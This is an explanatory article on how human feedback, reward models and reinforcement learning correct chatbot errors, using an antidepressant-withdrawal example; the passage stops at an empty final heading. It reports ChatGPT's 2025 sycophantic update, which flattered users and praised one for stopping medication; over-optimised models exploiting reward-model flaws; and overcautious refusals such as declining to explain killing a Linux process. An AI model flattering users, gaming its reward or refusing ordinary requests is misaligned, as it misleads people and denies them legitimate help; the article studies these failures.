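# How human feedback and error correction shape AI training, and when AI systems keep repeating harmful outputs

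## What does it mean to correct an AI system?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models that their developers have trained to answer questions and carry out requests. They sometimes give harmful answers, and correcting them means making those answers less likely. Developers usually can't promise that a harmful answer will never recur, because a language model has no stored list of answers from which an engineer could delete it.

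At each step, the model gives every word or word fragment some probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose a person asks a chatbot whether to stop a prescribed antidepressant abruptly. The model might, to use invented figures, give "No" a 90% chance of being the first word and "Yes" a 2% chance, with the rest going to openings like "That depends". Most people who ask would get a safe answer, but about one in fifty would get a reply that begins with "Yes". Since each new word depends on the words before it, that reply would probably go on to advise stopping abruptly.

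This is bad advice. The NHS tells patients not to stop suddenly and to reduce the dose slowly with a doctor's help, normally over several weeks or months (*Stopping or coming off antidepressants*). Withdrawal symptoms include trouble sleeping, unsteadiness, low mood and a feeling like an electric shock in the head. They usually start within five days and last a week or two, though some people have severe symptoms for months. Stopping abruptly also raises the chance of becoming unwell again, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Stopping antidepressants*.

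A case close to the example occurred in spring 2025, when a ChatGPT user wrote that they had stopped their "meds" and gone through a spiritual awakening. The chatbot's reply began "I am so proud of you" (CNN, 2025). The published part of the user's message does not include the name of any medicine. Gerken reported in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that OpenAI declined to comment on the case when the BBC asked.

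Chance also complicates safety testing. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a prompt which looked safe in one run could draw a harmful reply in another. Developers can turn the randomness up or down with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1.0, the average flip rate, a measure of how often the outcome for the same prompt changed between runs, was 19.4%. At zero, where the software is supposed to pick the most likely word, the rate was still 7.8%. So one sensible answer to the antidepressant question is weak evidence that the system will answer it safely again.

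### Pretraining, post-training and release

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine how it responds to any text. A large model has many billions of weights, which change during training but not during ordinary use.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next word in a huge collection of documents, and the training software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (a safety and testing document that accompanies a release), Anthropic describes using an automated crawler to collect part of this text from public websites. The public web includes both medical leaflets and forum posts by people who threw their pills away. A pretrained model can continue either kind of text, and nothing in this stage rewards it for giving good advice.

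Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's procedure. The model first trains on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a rating, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. When the ratings come from human judgements, or from a model trained on them, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Anthropic post-trains Claude towards a written statement of values that it calls a constitution, and uses crowd workers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. If a worker picks "please talk to your doctor first" over "yes, stop today", that choice can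 slightly change the model's weights.

A model's weights normally stop changing once it is released. According to *Model IDs and versioning*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the company does not update the weights of a model already released under a given name, and an updated version gets a new name. A chatbot therefore does not get better at medical questions just by answering a thousand of them. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe the experience that models accumulate in use as "entirely unexploited" under the prevailing approach, and they propose a way to extract lessons from users' interactions and train them back into the weights.

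Some companies already do a version of this. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the makers of the programming tool Cursor retrain its model, Composer, on users' reactions. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, they collect billions of word fragments from user interactions, convert the reactions into rewards, adjust the weights and test the new version before releasing it. The weights still stay fixed between versions, so a programmer's complaint can only affect a later version of the model.

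### Where a correction can land

Suppose the developer learns that the chatbot has told somebody "yes, stop today". The developer can change the weights by training the model further until that reply becomes rare, then release the new version. This correction reaches every user and keeps working without reminders, but it is slow because someone has to gather examples, run the training and check that nothing else got worse. A developer in a hurry can restore an older set of weights.

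Changing what surrounds a model is quicker than changing its weights. Most chatbots run with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places before every conversation, and the developer could add a line such as "Never advise anyone to stop a prescribed medicine suddenly." A filter can also check questions or replies and block the dangerous ones. These layers are separate from the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as a single model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Developers can also change filters after release without changing the weights, which is one reason a model's behaviour may shift slightly while its name stays the same.

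OpenAI used both remedies within two days in April 2025. On Friday 25 April, it finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. By Sunday the company could see the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it expected to remove much of the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours.

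However, correcting a model through instructions is imprecise. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of added guidance on eight models, using 230 questions about over-the-counter painkillers, such as whether it was safe to take another tablet yet. A reminder to check the drug's strength, the earlier doses, the time elapsed and any missing information made the models more cautious. They approved fewer forbidden doses, but the reminder sometimes lowered overall accuracy. A sheet of drug facts raised accuracy, but it could also make the models miss that a question lacked essential information. A line in the system prompt about antidepressants could similarly have unwanted effects, such as making the chatbot unhelpful to someone whose doctor has told them to stop a drug at once. A patch may also fix only the case that prompted it. Gradient Flow's *Why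 do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes a familiar cycle in which a team patches the prompt and closes the ticket, and "the same class of mistake eventually comes back".

A user can also correct the model within a conversation. If the person replies, "My doctor told me never to stop these suddenly," that sentence becomes part of the context, the text the model uses to produce its answer. The next reply will probably change, with no engineer involved. But the correction doesn't change the model's weights, so another user who asks the same question still has a 2% chance of getting the harmful reply, and so does the first user in a new chat. The effect can also fade within the same conversation.

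Some researchers exploit this difference in speed. *Learning, Fast and Slow* calls the weights "slow" and the context "fast", and puts task-specific lessons into the context so that the weights need to change less. On reasoning tasks, this combination needed as little as a third of the training samples required by reinforcement learning on the weights alone, and the resulting models stayed closer to the original.

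### Memory is not retraining

ChatGPT's memory feature is closer to note-taking than to learning, though many people assume that a chatbot which remembers them has learned from them. Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, published the instructions that an early version gave the model. Under these instructions, the model could write a note during a chat, and the note would "appear in the model set context below in future conversations." The model that reads the note has the same weights as the model other users get.

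OpenAI has since made the note-taking more elaborate. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how the feature, launched in April 2024, at first mostly saved things that users explicitly asked it to remember. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a background process that goes through past chats and writes its own summary. A 2026 version also revises notes as they go out of date, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" is later rewritten as a past trip. The model still receives the notes as context. OpenAI tells users in its help pages that information from past conversations "may be added to new ones", much like custom instructions.

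In the antidepressant example, memory can carry a correction into the same user's later chats, but not into other people's. If ChatGPT has noted that this user must taper the drug slowly, the note can influence later answers until the user deletes it or the system leaves it out. Notes can also prolong a fault. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

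### Single errors, persistence and amplification

A person who receives the reply "yes, stop today" cannot tell from it alone whether it is a single error, which rarely recurs, or a case of persistence, where the harmful output keeps appearing at about the same rate. At a steady 2%, ten thousand people asking the question would get about two hundred harmful replies, and to nearly everyone who received one, it would look like a single error. In amplification, the rate climbs, say from 2% to 6%, because the feedback rewards the output or because the output enters later training data.

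Telling these apart takes many repeated tests. If a model gives a harmful reply to a question 2% of the time, a tester who asks it twenty times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing only safe replies. The tester needs roughly 150 safe replies in a row to rule out a 2% rate with 95% confidence. A developer who retries the question only a few times after a fix may therefore close the case even though the fix changed nothing.

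Some errors depend little on the randomness in how a model generates its answers. Kousar and colleagues asked eight models every question five times. The models repeated their own most common answer in 80.5% to 93.6% of runs on average, but their accuracy was between 44.8% and 62.2%. The most consistent model, GPT-5.6-terra, was right on only 54.8% of the questions. In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day, because it checked the total against the daily maximum of 4,000 mg and ignored the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. Asking again is unlikely to fix a mistake like that, because the model will probably repeat the faulty step. The experiment shows that errors can recur when the same model is asked again, but only tests on successive versions can show whether they persist from one version to the next.

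The GPT-4o update is a probable case of amplification. Among other changes, it added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback was "likely amplifying the shift", since people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. If that is right, buttons meant to help users report mistakes were helping to cause them, though OpenAI did not isolate the effect of each change.

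### From game scores to human judgement

Reinforcement learning is much older than chatbots. It makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, much as animals learn from food and pain. In the classical form, a programmer writes the reward as a formula. This works well when success is easy to define, and by the mid-2010s programs had learned to play Atari video games from the score and Go from wins and losses. It works badly for a task like scrambling an egg, because no one knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot only for doing it properly.

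Researchers had been trying human ratings instead of formulas to score AI behaviour since at least the late 2000s, mostly in simple settings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the approach work on harder problems. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or a game, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices and scored the system's behaviour, while the person continued to compare new clips. This reduced the human time needed, which was the main obstacle. People judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, at three to five seconds per comparison, and about an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The judges only had to recognise a good backflip, and didn't need to be able to program or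 perform one.

OpenAI applied the method to language, first to continuing and summarising text and then to following instructions, in InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Since then, developers have added more sources of reward. Lockwood's technical notes on reinforcement learning list three possible sources of a response's score: "a reward model / judge / rules". The judge is typically another language model that grades the answer. Rules are automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct. OpenAI combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight given to each shapes the resulting model.

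Automatic checks are cheap to run, and flattery doesn't affect their results. But they are little help with the antidepressant question, because no program can test the reply "yes, stop today" by observing the withdrawal symptoms that follow. The training therefore depends on whether the person or model scoring the reply recognises the danger.

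## How does a human judgement become a change in the model?

A rater's choice changes a chatbot's weights indirectly, through a reward model. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the antidepressant question. Reply A tells the user not to stop suddenly and to ask their doctor about lowering the dose in steps. Reply B is "yes, stop today". The rater picks A, and the choice joins tens of thousands of others. A reward model learns from them to predict raters' choices, and reinforcement learning uses its predictions as the score for the chatbot's replies. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reward models as proxies because the chatbot trains on predicted choices instead of real ones.

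*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail an early version of this process, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors using a screening test, partly to find people who were good at spotting harmful outputs. The contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so this is a quick way to collect them.

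The last stage, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, because the reward model scored all the outputs. For the largest model, this stage took less than 2% of the computing used for pretraining. Raters preferred the resulting model's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time.

### From a choice to a score

As with the backflip, judging an answer is easier than producing one, and Lambert gives this as a reason comparisons work so well. Raters often mark their choice on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but developers commonly keep only which reply the rater preferred.

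The preferred reply may still be a bad answer. If the two replies were "yes, stop today" and "halve the dose tomorrow and stop on Friday", the rater could only record which was less bad. Some projects let raters reject both. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected more than 40,000 comparisons for the chipmaker Nvidia and removed every one in which a rater had marked that neither response was valid. This keeps pairs of bad replies out of the data, but the reward model then learns nothing from them.

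Most developers turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each reply has a score, r, and the chance that a rater prefers one reply depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, each reply wins half the time. A reply that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is four points ahead wins 98% of the time. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these percentages, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

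The reward model starts with poor guesses about these scores, and training improves them by reducing a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply)

The loss is large when the reward model gave a low probability to the rater's choice. If it scores A and B equally, the loss is 0.69. If it puts A four points ahead, the loss falls to 0.02, and if it puts B four points ahead, the loss is 4.02. The training software adjusts the reward model's weights to lower the average loss, and the comparisons the model got wrong by the widest margin have the most effect. The rater's click therefore raises A's score a little and lowers B's.

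When many raters judge the same pair, the best-fitting gap depends on how they split. A gap of 4 fits best when about 55 raters choose the safe reply for every one who chooses "yes, stop today". If nobody ever chose the harmful reply, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, however wide it became. Lambert notes that developers usually train the reward model on the comparisons only once so that it does not fit them too closely.

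The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the reply's score. It therefore starts with what it learned about medicines in pretraining, and it can score replies no rater has seen. Training it on comparisons of replies about sertraline, a common antidepressant, may also lower the score it gives to bad advice about venlafaxine, another antidepressant. This makes the method affordable, since no company could pay people to judge every reply.

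The reward model is also a source of many errors. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) argue that an accurate reward model would need an impractical amount of feedback, and that reward models trained on less give wrong scores to some unfamiliar inputs. A milder problem of this sort may explain why InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the reward model learned to score hedging highly in general.

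### From a score to new weights

During reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes a reply and the reward model scores it. An algorithm compares the score with a predicted score for that prompt, then adjusts the chatbot's weights to make the words in the reply more likely if it scored higher than predicted and less likely if it scored lower. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discourages large changes in any single step.

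Developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective in this form:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models distribute their probabilities. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the replies the new model gives, and it is zero when the two models are identical. Here β is the optimisation pressure, so a larger β weakens the penalty and lets the model move further from where it started. Many papers use β for the inverse, in which case a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

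The penalty exists because the reward model is more reliable on replies like the ones it trained on, but it does not preserve all of the model's other abilities. InstructGPT got worse at several standard language tests. According to the longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a stronger penalty reduced the reward and never fully restored the scores on two of those tests. Mixing some pretraining text back into the training worked better.

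If training worked perfectly, the objective would have an exact solution:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After multiplying, one divides every result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose that before this stage the model gives the safe reply 95% of the time and "yes, stop today" 5% of the time. The reward model scores the harmful reply 4 points below the safe one, and β is 1. Only the gap matters, so we can set the safe score to 0 and the harmful score to −4. Multiplying each probability by exp(score/β) leaves the safe reply at 0.95 and reduces the harmful one to 0.05 × exp(−4), or about 0.00092. Dividing by the total, 0.95092, gives the harmful reply a probability of about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,040.

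With smaller gaps, the same calculation gives weaker corrections:

| Score gap | Raters choosing the safe reply | Harmful replies after training (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.1% |

At a given β, the more consistently raters reject the harmful reply, the further its probability falls. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling the gap. With a gap of 4 and a β of 2, the probability of the harmful reply falls to about 1 in 57,000.

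The exponential of any number is positive, so for any finite gap and β, a reply that had some probability before training still has some afterwards. The ideal solution leaves some chance of the harmful reply because of the penalty. In the example, eliminating the last 0.1% would add 0.0039 points to the average reward but 0.0048 to the penalty, making the objective slightly worse. Under the ideal solution, if a million people asked the question, about 960 would get the harmful reply.

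The formula also doesn't account for whether an answer is medically correct. If raters favoured "yes, stop today" by the same four points, its probability would rise from 5% to 74%.

Real training only approximates this solution. Shapira and colleagues say PPO should come close if it runs long enough on a sufficiently flexible model. But a run may stop earlier, and a reply that never appears during training gets no score of its own.

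### Training without a reward model or a human rater

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, uses this solution in reverse. Because a reply's new probability depends on its old probability and its reward, the difference in reward between two replies can be calculated from their old and new probabilities. In the example, the safe reply became 1.05 times as likely and the harmful one about 52 times less likely. Multiplying these gives about 54.6, or exp(4), which corresponds to the four-point gap in reward.

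DPO puts this implied gap into the Bradley-Terry loss:

implied gap = (1/β) × [log(new/old) for the chosen reply − log(new/old) for the rejected reply]

The developer then trains the chatbot directly on the rater's choices. Chaudhari and colleagues describe this as replacing reinforcement learning with a reformulation of the objective. In its basic form, the method needs no separate reward model, and the chatbot does not have to write new replies during training. The method still uses the starting model, which supplies the old probabilities. The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so it can fall even if both become less likely, as long as the probability of "yes, stop today" falls faster.

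Both methods need pairs of replies, but chatbot users mostly see one reply at a time and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can learn from these single labels. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose account of how people weigh gains and losses inspired its loss function. A thumbs-down on "yes, stop today" makes that reply less likely relative to the starting model. But a thumbs-down carries less information than a pair, because it does not show what the user would have preferred.

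In other methods, known as AI feedback, a language model makes some or all of the comparisons. Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert describes a contract worth about $500,000, with data arriving over six weeks, as relatively small.

According to Lambert, Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the earliest documented large-scale use of model-generated data in this kind of training. The company wrote a list of principles, and a model used them to criticise and revise its own answers before being trained on the revised versions. A model also compared pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replaced human ones in the later steps. In early versions, the researchers could check whether the model gave "A" or "B" a higher probability as its next word. Now the judging model usually explains its reasoning before it chooses.

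Since late 2024, developers have also increasingly used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. A rubric for the antidepressant question might add five points for warning against stopping abruptly, add three for mentioning withdrawal symptoms, and subtract two for suggesting a schedule without asking which drug the person takes. A language model checks each item and adds up the score. People often still decide what counts as a good answer, but by writing principles or instructions instead of judging each reply.

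AI judges can be biased too. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which made the comparisons for several popular datasets, tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models.

### How often raters agree

In 2022, InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time when choosing between two replies. Random choices would agree half the time. A separate group, whose choices did not go into the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarisation project agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

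Recent figures are not much higher. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between human raters on a sample of 300 comparisons. The AI raters in the same test agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. They may have been more careful than the people, or they may have shared habits.

Agreement falls quickly as the number of raters grows. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed about a quarter of the time. On those turns, an AI judge scored 0.93 out of 1 for agreement with the humans on a yes-or-no label. It did worse on the turns where the humans had disagreed.

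People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten participants repeated comparisons after three days. They favoured the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6%, not far above chance, when they had called it "slightly better".

Some datasets report far better agreement, partly because their makers remove judgements that disagree. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements for each comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if those three were still far apart. The remaining judgements had an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Removing outliers makes sense if they result from carelessness, but it also removes real differences of opinion.

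The choice of raters can decide what counts as harmful. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many recorded choices are not preferences, because people make up an answer on the spot when they have no view on a question. The antidepressant question is probably one of the easier cases, at least for raters who know about withdrawal. A developer who averages over all prompts will still mix firm judgements like that one with answers that are close to random.

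### How well reward models predict the raters

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. These scores are better than they look, because if raters agree with one another only 72.6% of the time, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match an individual rater between 73% and 84% of the time. It would be 73% if raters split evenly on just over half of the pairs of responses and agreed completely on the rest, and 84% if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

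Training on much more data has not made reward models much better at predicting which reply people prefer in ordinary conversation. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model trained on more than five million human comparisons from Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots' answers. It picked the reply that people had preferred 74.2% of the time for everyday questions, 73.9% for coding and 71.5% for a mixture of specialist subjects, including medicine. In maths, where one answer is often wrong, it reached 87.5%. A smaller public reward model scored between 57% and 71%. The test left out ties. Each subject had only 120 to 376 comparisons, so differences of a few points mean little.

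Today's chatbots give better answers, and two good answers are harder to rank, so the similar figures for 2022 and 2026 are not evidence of a lack of progress. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models' scores tracked human ratings less closely when the replies were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. Predicting a particular person's taste is harder still. The open reward models listed in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) were right between 48% and 75% of the time.

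How accurate a reward model needs to be depends on the task. *OSReward* (2026), a test of AI judges on computer-use tasks, gives about 90% accuracy as a common working threshold for training on a reward. The best judge in the test, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%. Accuracy on everyday conversation is well below that threshold, although "which reply do you prefer?" has no correct answer in the way a computer-use question often does.

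Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most here. A reward model could be right on 90% of comparisons and still favour "yes, stop today" whenever the user sounds desperate to quit. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a high score on a general test was necessary for good reinforcement learning but did not guarantee it, because the result also depended on how the reward model fitted the training run.

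### Training too hard

A reward model that is right most of the time can still ruin a chatbot if training pushes too hard for high scores from it. OpenAI's 2020 paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback* demonstrates this with models trained to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers varied the strength of the penalty. People liked the summaries more after moderate training, but with too much training the summaries got much worse even as the reward model's scores kept rising. One post was by a 28-year-old man who wondered whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The over-trained summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended in a string of abuse.

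This is over-optimisation. The score is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and past some point raising it further makes the model worse. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, often put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The formula from the antidepressant example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward model correctly gives the harmful reply −4 but mistakenly gives +6 to a strange wording of the same advice, which the starting model produces once in 100,000 replies. With β at 0.5, the harmful advice falls from 5% to 0.7% of replies, and with β at 1 it falls to 0.5%. At 1.5 it rises to 8%, and at 2 it reaches 63%, nearly all in the strange wording. Meanwhile, the average reward has risen from −0.2 to 3.8, so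 a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going very well. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, a few rare replies with very high scores can come to dominate as β grows.

A reward model can acquire such flaws in ordinary ways. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that when the data included comparisons with opposite preferences, the reward model tended to rely on irrelevant features such as the format of the text. In OpenAI's summarisation work, raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models ended up writing summaries of the maximum permitted length.

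Too much training can also make a model uselessly cautious. Some chatbots in 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means closing a program. Lambert attributes this partly to the developers' guidelines and the system prompts, and thinks the explanation people gave, "too much RLHF", is too simple. A chatbot with the same fault might refuse to discuss antidepressants at all, so it wouldn't say "yes, stop today", but it also wouldn't tell people to taper.

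Developers can look for over-optimisation by keeping a second reward model out of the training. Anthropic researchers did this in 2022 by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained the chatbot against one and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. The check is limited because reward models that learned from the same raters may share the same flaws. Lambert observes in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that the training run for the GPT-4o update had looked healthy on OpenAI's own metrics.

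A stronger penalty helps but slows training, and how far a model has moved is only a rough guide to the risk of over-optimisation. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* found that the rise and fall followed simple curves in experiments that used a synthetic reward in place of human preferences. But for the same amount of optimisation, reinforcement learning moved the model's outputs much further, as measured by KL, than best-of-n did. In best-of-n, the model writes n replies and the software keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the weights unchanged. DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

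Lambert considers the problem unavoidable as long as the reward comes from a learned model, but developers can respond by going back to the raters. Ouyang and colleagues describe a cycle in which people compare replies from the newest model, a new reward model learns from those comparisons, and the chatbot trains again. Raters would hardly ever have seen a strange wording that the old model produced once in 100,000 replies. When it appears in more than half of the replies, they will see it immediately, and their choices can teach the next reward model to give it a low score.

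## Which mistakes does trial and error reach, and which does it miss?

During reinforcement learning, a model gets scores only for the replies it writes. If it often writes "yes, stop today", that reply gets many low scores and soon becomes rarer. If it writes that only once in 100,000 replies, the mistake may never get a score.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several replies to the same prompt, scores them and subtracts the group's average score, rather than a predicted score, from each. Replies above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose seven of eight replies to the antidepressant question advise tapering and score 1, while the eighth is "yes, stop today" and scores 0. The average is 0.875, so each safe reply is 0.125 above it and the harmful one is 0.875 below. The push against the harmful reply is therefore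 seven times as strong as that in favour of any one safe reply.

If all eight replies are safe, or all eight are harmful, every score equals the average and the group doesn't change the model. If each reply has probability p of being harmful and each group has G replies, the chance of such a wasted group is p^G + (1 − p)^G, a formula given in *Stable-MM-R1* (2026). Wasted groups are common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a training run on school maths problems, with groups of four, in which 69% of 800 logged groups were entirely right or entirely wrong. A reward model would usually give eight safe replies slightly different scores, so training would still change the model, but only by favouring some safe replies over others, perhaps for their tone or length.

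### Why rare mistakes fade slowly

A case with only two possible replies shows how the push depends on rarity. Suppose the harmful reply has probability p, the safe one has probability 1 − p, and the safe reply scores D points more. The average score is then pD below the safe reply's score and (1 − p)D above the harmful reply's.

Training acts on the log-odds of the harmful reply, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that reply. A small rise in the log-odds raises log p by (1 − p) times as much and lowers log(1 − p) by p times as much. To get the expected push on the log-odds, we multiply three numbers for each reply and add the results: its probability, its score minus the average score, and the sensitivity of its log-probability to the log-odds.

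harmful reply: p × [−(1 − p)D] × (1 − p)

safe reply: (1 − p) × pD × (−p)

total: −p(1 − p)D

The minus sign means the harmful reply becomes less likely. The strength of the push is p(1 − p) times the difference in reward, so it is greatest when the two replies are equally common.

| Harmful replies at the start | p(1 − p) | Wasted groups of eight | Steps to halve the harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
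| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | 100 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 66% | about 440 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 99.2% | about 20,600 |

The last column assumes that every step uses the antidepressant question and is sized so that 100 steps would halve a 50% rate. The ideal reward formula would cut the rate of a rare harmful reply by at least as large a factor as that of a common one, but a real training run may stop long before it reaches that ideal.

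The two-reply result is a special case of a theorem in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023). When the scores of the model's replies to a prompt vary little, the expected push from that prompt is close to zero. This also holds for PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. Training software often rescales the adjustment at each step, but that does little to correct a rare mistake, because most of the total adjustment still comes from prompts with more varied scores.

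### Mistakes that never turn up

Suppose each reply has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing some fault. The chance that none of 10,000 training samples contains it is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. In 10 million conversations after release, the fault should occur about 100 times. A developer would need roughly 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a single low score among 300,000 would barely change the weights. Training against similar mistakes may still make the fault rarer, since all replies depend on the same weights.

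Testing before release can also miss rare failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write it instead. Automated graders then look for misbehaviour. The method can detect a new kind of misbehaviour that occurs in about 0.003% of conversations, or 300 in 10 million. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

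Models that look safe can still give harmful replies on rare occasions. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the safest of the five, Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and it was probably wrong about some of them. Such errors matter more with 10,000 samples, because one answer judged harmful is enough for the request to be counted.

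### When the right answer is the rare one

The factor p(1 − p) is as small when p is 99.9% as when it is 0.1%. A model that nearly always gives the harmful reply hardly ever writes the safe one, so training can rarely reward it.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how rare a behavior can be in training before reinforcement learning fails to teach it. They trained very small language models on puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest, but if the key fails twice, switching to a hammer is the better choice. They controlled how often the training games showed this switch, then applied reinforcement learning. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did. Those runs kept rewarding the key, which usually worked, and this cut the model's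 already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

The number of groups expected to contain at least one win with the hammer predicted whether a run would learn the switch. With about 35 such groups, a run had a 50% chance of learning it, and with about 80, a 90% chance. More training could therefore help in some cases that had looked hopeless. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at 1 in 232. Larger groups were a poor use of the same budget because a second win in a group adds little to the first.

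Partial credit is another way to teach rare behaviour. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular line from a film. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably, while a smaller one that started at about 0.5% never learned. When the researchers also rewarded near misses, reinforcement learning could teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produced. However, this requires a scorer that can identify which wrong replies are closer to the right one, which is simple for a film quotation but much harder for medical advice.

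### A missing emergency treatment

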